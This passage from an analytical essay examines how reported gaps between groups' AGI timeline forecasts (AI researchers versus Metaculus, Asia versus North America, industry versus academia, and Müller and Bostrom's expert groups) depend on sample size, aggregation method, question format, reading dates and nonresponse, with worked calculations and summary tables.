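Even where one group's median is about twice the other's, it is far from certain which of two people, one chosen at random from each group, will give the higher forecast. Murphy and colleagues write that, across all the forecasts that clearly measure AI progress, a random expert is "16% more likely" than chance would suggest to predict faster progress than a random member of the public. This is a δ of 0.16, so the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time.

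A gap can also be statistically clear when the groups overlap almost completely. On the question about rapid AI progress by 2030, the public's average answer was 26% and the experts' was 23%. The reported 95% confidence intervals, 25.5% to 26.4% and 22.1% to 23.7%, do not overlap. Yet the middle half of the public's answers ran from 12% to 35%, and the experts' from 10% to 30%. The confidence intervals also look too narrow, since these quartiles and the group sizes imply intervals about twice as wide, although even those would not overlap. titotal's criticism of the question's wording applies here too.

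#### Why a gap can matter despite the overlap

A gap between groups can matter even when their forecasts overlap. In the example, about 8% of group A expect AGI within five years, compared with under 4% of group B. A modest shift in the centre more than doubles the share of people with very early dates, who matter most to anyone preparing for AGI to arrive soon.

The shift can also change a decision that depends on a threshold. About 59% of group A expect AGI within 25 years, compared with 43% of group B. A government might be willing to start a long project only if most of its advisers expected AGI within 25 years. It would then start the project if group A advised it, but not if group B did.

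The overlap between the communities' forecasts undermines statements such as "forecasters expect AGI soon and researchers don't", which imply that the members of each community agree. Large enough samples can still show that one community's median is ten years earlier, despite the overlap.

### Sampling error in small groups

When individual dates vary this much, the median of a small sample is imprecise. For lognormal dates, the standard error of the logarithm of a sample median is about 1.25 × *s* ÷ √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms and *n* is the number of people. With 50 people from each group, the standard error of the difference between the two medians is about 0.25. The true difference is ln(30 ÷ 20), or 0.41, which is only 1.6 standard errors. A difference usually has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant. The results for several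 group sizes are:

| People per group | True gap in standard errors | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the medians come out in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 21% | 13% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 37% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 63% | 1% |
| 150 | 2.8 | 80% | 0.3% |

A study with 50 people per group would therefore miss this real ten-year gap more than half the time. A test that ranks all the answers, such as the Mann–Whitney test that Murphy and colleagues use, makes fuller use of the data and would find the gap about half the time. So a finding of "no significant difference" between groups of this size is weak evidence that they agree.

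Many comparisons together can provide stronger evidence. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair among their four types of expert on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant. Chance alone would produce about 20. If every pair had differed as much as groups A and B do, a rank test with 70 people per group would have found a significant difference in about 60% of the comparisons. The result is therefore evidence against differences of that size across all pairs and forecasts, but not against smaller differences or large ones on a few questions.

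Published gaps between groups' AGI timelines often rest on small samples. The 14-year gap in the 2022 tournament came from about 33 superforecasters and 23 experts. If their dates were spread about as widely as ESPAI's, the gap was only about 1.4 standard errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey had roughly 200 experts and 50 superforecasters. Assuming the same spread, its three-year gap was about 0.7 standard errors, which sampling error alone could easily explain. The typical expert's own forecast was also far wider than that gap, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

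Samotsvety's 2023 estimate came from eight forecasters. With that few, a 95% confidence interval for the median has to run from the earliest answer to the latest, here 2034 to 2060. The interval is relevant only if the eight represent a larger population, such as skilled forecasters in general. Their median has no sampling error as a description of what those eight people believed.

### What a comparison should report

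Readers need at least three things besides each group's central date: the quartiles of the individual answers, the number of people in each group, and a confidence interval for the gap itself. For the invented groups, a sample of 50 people from each that happened to match the true values could be reported like this:

| | Median | Middle half | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 years | 10 to 39 years | 50 |
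| Group B | 30 years | 15 to 59 years | 50 |

Group B's median is 1.5 times group A's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes 1, so the samples do not establish which group expects AGI sooner, but they are compatible with a very large gap.

A comparison of two groups needs an interval around the gap between their dates, because the groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the gap is statistically significant. For example, if two estimates each have a standard error of one year and lie three years apart, their 95% intervals overlap, but the difference is 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. An analyst with the individual answers can calculate the interval for the gap by resampling. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from each group's respondents, with repeats allowed, recalculates both dates and the gap, and repeats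 this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. This method works with mean or median aggregation, and with answers of "never" as long as the aggregation still gives each group a date.

For a single group, Adamczewski recommends shading the middle half of individual curves around the combined one, and has "very high" confidence that this improves on earlier charts. He suggests summarizing ESPAI 2023 by saying that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, while the middle half of experts give it anywhere from 1% to 60%. He advises against reducing the survey to the single year by which the chance reaches 50%. A comparison of communities could present each one this way and also show the interval for the gap between them.

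## Reported gaps recalculated under other choices

Using the published dates, the 2023 gap between AI researchers (2047) and Metaculus forecasters (2039) is eight years. Changing one choice at a time can make it as small as one year or as large as 77. Gaps between researchers from different regions, between industry and academia, and between kinds of expert can be recalculated in the same way, as far as the published figures allow.

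### AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters

#### When the Metaculus date was read

The Metaculus date of 2039, which Grace and colleagues took from Epoch AI, was a year old when researchers answered ESPAI 2023. Other readings exist from around the times of the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. All the dates in the table are published, except that 2033 is a conversion of "about 10" years, and the gaps are computed from them:

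| ESPAI date | Metaculus date | Gap (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 (June to August 2022) | Mid-2057 (spring or summer 2022) | 3 years |
| 2060 (June to August 2022) | 2039 (11 October 2022) | 21 years |
| 2047 (October 2023) | 2039 (11 October 2022) | 8 years |
| 2047 (October 2023) | About 2033 (24 March 2023) | 14 years |
| 2047 (October 2023) | October 2031 (by July 2023) | 16 years |

The March 2023 reading comes from Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The readings of mid-2057 and October 2031 come from The Decoder.

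The three-year gap is the least certain. The Decoder's article gives mid-2057 as the Metaculus estimate "a year ago". The article mentions GPT-4, released in March 2023, and another site reposted it on 18 July 2023, so the estimate could be up to three months older than the start of ESPAI 2022. The Metaculus estimate was falling fast at the time. Even so, the two communities may have been close together in early 2022 and far apart by October. Part of the gap may exist only because Metaculus forecasters can update at any time, while a survey's forecast stays fixed until the next round.

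The same problem affects current comparisons. The gap between the Metaculus forecast and the researchers' date of 2047 was 14 years in the February 2026 reading that 80,000 Hours reported, and it is 17 years in the current one, although the researchers' date still comes from 2023.

#### Question format, aggregation and definition

The next table keeps the Metaculus date fixed and changes the researchers' date. The medians come from the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated.

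| Researchers' date in 2023 | Status of the date | Gap to 2039 (computed) | Gap to October 2031 (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, both formats, average curve: 2047 | Published | 8 years | 16 years |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities, average curve: 2040 | Computed (2023 + 17) | 1 year | 9 years |
| HLMI, fixed years, average curve: 2057 | Computed (2023 + 34) | 18 years | 26 years |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities, median: 2043 | Computed (2023 + 20) | 4 years | 12 years |
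| HLMI, fixed years, median: 2063 | Computed (2023 + 40) | 24 years | 32 years |
| Progress in respondents' own areas, extrapolated: 2042 | Computed (2023 + 19) | 3 years | 11 years |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median: 2073 | Published | 34 years | 42 years |
| FAOL, average curve: 2116 | Published | 77 years | 85 years |

The researchers' date is later in every row. The gap comes close to zero only if we use the fixed-probability answers and the old Metaculus reading. With the 2023 reading, the gap is at least nine years.

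Neither ESPAI format is clearly fairer to compare with Metaculus, where forecasters shape a whole probability curve. An analyst could get a small gap by choosing the fixed-probabilities format or a large one by choosing fixed years. Combining the two is a reasonable compromise, but the resulting eight-year gap is an average of two very different results.

The extrapolated date comes from a separate ESPAI question, in which respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. The method assumes constant progress, although most respondents said progress had sped up. Also, the typical area reaching human level is not the same as AI doing every task. The result is therefore a weak substitute for an HLMI date,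 but it suggests that some researchers' views of their own fields imply an earlier date than their direct forecasts do.

The gap is also smaller at the early end of the curves. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025, two years earlier. The eight-year gap becomes about nine percentage points when measured as a difference in probability at 2047. Researchers put the chance by that year at 50%, and linear interpolation between Epoch AI's figures for 2039 and 2050 gives about 59% for Metaculus.

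#### What the Metaculus question requires

Metaculus asks about a single system that must pass the Turing test, handle physical tasks, have expertise in many fields and be able to explain what it does. At least some humans can meet each criterion. HLMI, by contrast, does not have to be a single system.

Matching some people on a list of tests is in most respects easier than outperforming workers at everything. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their paper on the 2016 round of ESPAI, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) expect less demanding definitions to produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Two communities with identical beliefs should therefore show some gap in the reported direction when asked about these different definitions.

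Two features of the Metaculus question, however, make its forecasts later, so correcting for them would widen the gap. The question requires a single system, and, as Leong points out, it asks when that system will be publicly known, while HLMI only has to be feasible. If a year passed between feasibility and announcement, correcting for that delay would widen the gap from eight years to nine. No published survey appears to have asked the same people both questions, so the net effect of the definitions is unknown.

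#### The weight of recent forecasts

Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes its date less precise than the number of forecasters suggests. If all 314 forecasts were active in October 2022, the newest 23 or so had half the total weight, and the estimate was about as precise as one from 65 equally weighted forecasts. If Metaculus users disagreed about as much as ESPAI respondents, and we treat them as a random sample of similar people, the 95% interval around 2039 would run from roughly 2035 to 2045. Sampling error could explain a good part of the eight-year gap, but probably not all of it.

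Counting everyone equally might also have given a later date and so a smaller gap. The estimate had been falling, so older forecasts that nobody had updated were probably later than new ones. The published figures don't show how much smaller the gap would be.

### How far nonrespondents would have to differ

Suppose nonresponse among researchers were the only cause of the gap. At a response rate of 15%, the bias is 0.85 times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, so an eight-year gap requires a difference of 8 ÷ 0.85 = 9.4 years. Respondents expected HLMI in 24 years, so nonrespondents would have to expect it in 14.6. The mean for everyone would then be 0.15 × 24 + 0.85 × 14.6 = 16 years, or 2039. The same calculation for other versions of the gap gives:

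| Version of the gap | Gap | Difference needed (computed) | Nonrespondents' date (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, 2022 Metaculus reading | 1 year | 1.2 years | 15.8 years away |
| Both formats, 2022 reading | 8 years | 9.4 years | 14.6 years away |
| Fixed years, 2022 reading | 18 years | 21.2 years | 12.8 years away |
| Both formats, 2023 reading | 16 years | 18.8 years | 5.2 years away |
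| Fixed years, 2023 reading | 26 years | 30.6 years | 3.4 years away |

These figures wrongly treat the published dates as means. Using probabilities avoids this problem because ESPAI's curve is an average of probabilities. The curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so it is at about 35% in 2039. For all researchers to average 50% by 2039, nonrespondents would have to average (0.50 − 0.15 × 0.35) ÷ 0.85 = 53%, which is 18 points more than respondents. For all researchers to average 50% by 2031, the date Metaculus gave in 2023, nonrespondents would have to average 55%, compared with respondents' 20%.

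A difference of 9.4 years between nonrespondents and respondents is possible but unlikely. If some nonrespondents expected HLMI in five years and the rest agreed with respondents, the early group would have to include about half of all nonrespondents to produce that difference (9.4 ÷ 19). Only about 15% of respondents who received fixed probabilities gave a 50% date within seven years. ESPAI's comparison with nonrespondents suggests corrections of only a year or two. Overrepresentation of people who are keen on AI would probably make the true gap larger than the reported one.

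A difference of one or two years is plausible and would be enough to erase the one-year gap, so that gap is very weak evidence about whether the communities disagree. The differences needed to erase the gaps in the last two rows are not credible, because the average nonrespondent in 2023 would have had to expect HLMI by about 2029 or earlier.

Selection on the Metaculus side could explain the gap more easily. If Metaculus users are a tiny fraction of all capable forecasters, the rest would need to expect AGI only about eight years later to close the gap. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 on a similar question, 21 years later than the Metaculus forecast that October. AI researchers may therefore differ from Metaculus users without differing from skilled forecasters in general.

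### Researchers educated in Asia and in North America

The regional comparison avoids most of the problems of the Metaculus comparison, because everyone received the same survey and AI Impacts combined the answers in the same way. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

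The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The years in this table are published, and the ratios are computed:

| Event, 2016 survey | Asia | North America | Gap | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 years | 74 years | 44 years | 2.5 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
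| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

People from Asia gave the earlier date in every case but one, though the two groups nearly agreed about truck drivers. The exception was the job of AI researcher, which respondents educated in Europe expected to be automatable in 80 years, 29 years sooner than those from Asia. The Asian respondents were therefore not more optimistic about everything. But only 97 people answered the question on full automation, so the regional figures for occupations are probably imprecise.

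The 11-year gap that Grace and colleagues report for 2023 is between respondents educated in Asia and those from all other regions combined. The paper shows a separate curve for North America but gives no date for it. The 44-year and 11-year gaps therefore come from different comparisons and do not show that the gap fell by three-quarters.

We can still put a rough upper limit on the 2023 gap between North America and Asia. North Americans were 414 of the 985 respondents from outside Asia, or 42%. If we treat the combined date for those 985 as an average, and Europeans and others expected HLMI no earlier than Asians did, the gap was at most 11 ÷ 0.42 = 26 years. It could have stayed at 44 years only if Europeans and others expected HLMI about 13 years earlier than Asians did. So the gap in years has very probably shrunk.

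The relative gap may not have shrunk. The overall HLMI forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023. A 44-year gap that shrank in the same proportion would now be about 23 years (44 × 24 ÷ 45), which is within the limit of 26.

#### Could the method have produced this gap?

Sampling error is not a good explanation for either gap. If opinions within each region vary about as much as in ESPAI 2023 as a whole, the 11-year gap in 2023 would be roughly eight standard errors. The 44-year gap in 2016 would be about four, even if only 60 people from each region had answered.

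Aggregation could in principle have exaggerated the gap, because a large minority of extreme sceptics can delay the 50% point of an average curve. But if most North Americans had the same beliefs as Asians, moving the North American date from 30 years to 74 would require about a third of North Americans to expect HLMI never, or only after many centuries. Sceptics are probably not that common, since about 15% of all respondents who received fixed probabilities in 2023 gave a 50% date more than 50 years away.

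Even when response rates differ, the gap is wrong only if respondents are untypical of their region, and in different ways in each region. At the 2016 response rate of 21%, erasing the 44-year gap would require a difference of 44 ÷ 0.79 = 56 years between respondents and nonrespondents in one region, or 28 years in each region, in opposite directions. In the second case, Asian nonrespondents would expect HLMI in 58 years and North American ones in 46, the reverse of the order among respondents. Such strong and opposite selection is hard to believe, because the 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. Erasing the 11-year gap of 2023 would require a difference of about 13 years in one region, which is less far-fetched.

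Grace and colleagues report that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because the gap recurred, it is very unlikely to be a fluke in one sample or a reaction to some event in 2016, but it could still reflect an error that the survey's design repeats. All three rounds used nearly the same questions and recruited authors from the same two conferences, with four other venues added in 2023. If the Asian graduates who publish at those venues expect HLMI sooner than other AI researchers from Asia do, that bias would appear in every round.

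Respondents' answering habits could also recur. In 2023, Asian graduates gave higher median probabilities than graduates from Europe and North America both to human extinction or similar disempowerment (10% compared with 5%) and to an extremely good outcome (15% compared with 10%). They may expect AI to have more extreme effects, or tend to give higher probabilities in general. A general tendency to give higher probabilities would make HLMI seem earlier when people supply probabilities for fixed years, but not necessarily when they supply years for fixed probabilities. Anyone could check for this in the public data by calculating the regional gap separately for each format.

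The surveys use the location of a person's first degree only as a proxy for country of origin, so even a gap free of these errors would not show that education in Asia causes people to predict early dates.

### Industry and academic researchers

Industry researchers were 61% as common among ESPAI's 2023 respondents as among nonrespondents. As with the regions, this underrepresentation does not by itself bias a comparison with academics, as long as the industry researchers who answered are typical of industry.

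Having fewer industry researchers among respondents makes the estimated gap between industry and academia only slightly less precise. In 2016, 21% of respondents worked in industry. If the share was the same among the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI in 2023, about 360 of them worked in industry. With ESPAI's usual spread of answers, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 3.3 years. It would have been about 2.8 years if industry researchers had been as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.

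Selective response within industry is the greater danger. Imagine 1,000 industry researchers, of whom 200 work at leading AI companies and expect HLMI in 10 years, while the other 800 expect it in 24, as academics do. Their true mean is 21.2 years, 2.8 years earlier than academics. If 4% of the first group and 11.5% of the second respond, the sample contains 8 people from leading companies and 92 others, with a mean of 22.9 years. The reported gap is 1.1 years, less than half the true one. A 10% response rate in both groups would also produce a sample of 100, with the correct gap of 2.8 years.

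The published results don't show which of these is closer to the truth, because Grace and colleagues give no separate HLMI dates for industry and academia. They report that both groups gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction, but that is little evidence about timelines. The categories may also overlap, since 82% of respondents in 2016 worked in academia and 21% in industry, a total of 103%. Counting some people in both groups would make the groups look more alike.

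### Means and medians between kinds of expert

Müller and Bostrom published both the median and the mean of each group's answers, so their survey shows how far the choice of average can change a gap. In this table, computed from their dates, a positive number means that the first group expects human-level AI later:

| Groups compared | 50% year, medians | 50% year, means | 90% year, medians |
|---|---|---|---|
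| Philosophy conference and AGI conferences | 8 years | 19 years | 15 years |
| Greek AI association and most cited authors | 0 years | 25 years | 23 years |
| Philosophy conference and most cited authors | −2 years | 20 years | 10 years |

The Greek researchers and the most cited authors have the same median forecast, but their means are 25 years apart. Participants in the philosophy conference have a slightly earlier median than the most cited authors but a much later mean. A few very late answers dominate the means and make them imprecise. The standard deviations that Müller and Bostrom report imply a standard error of about 44 years for the 25-year gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

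The 2016 ESPAI paper compares its machine learning researchers' date of 2057 with medians from a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which asked an almost identical question. Those medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. According to the paper, these gaps of four and eight years are not evidence of a substantial difference between groups of experts. ESPAI's usual average curve for 2016 gives 2061 instead of 2057, which reduces the gaps to zero and four years.

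### The effect of each choice

| Published gap | Shrinks it | Reverses it | Widens it | Leaves it unchanged | Could not be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and Metaculus, 2023 (8 years) | Fixed probabilities only; the 10% point | No choice tried at the 50% point | Fixed years only; medians within both formats combined; the 2023 Metaculus reading; FAOL | – | Identical wording; equal weights on Metaculus; nonrespondents' dates |
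| Asia and North America, 2016 (44 years) | Any of the four occupations | No choice tried | FAOL; comparing China with the United States | Unequal response rates alone | Medians by region; the gap in each format; nonrespondents' dates |
| Industry and academia (no dates published) | – | – | – | Underrepresentation of industry alone | The gap itself; selective response within industry |
| Philosophy and AGI conferences (8 years) | The 10% point | No choice tried | Means; the 90% point | – | Nonrespondents' dates |
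| Greek association and most cited authors (0 years) | – | – | Means; the 90% point | – | Nonrespondents' dates |
| Philosophy conference and most cited authors (2 years) | The 10% point | Means; the 90% point | – | – | Nonrespondents' dates |
| Machine learning researchers and Walsh's AI experts (4 years) | Average curve | No choice tried | – | – | Nonrespondents' dates |
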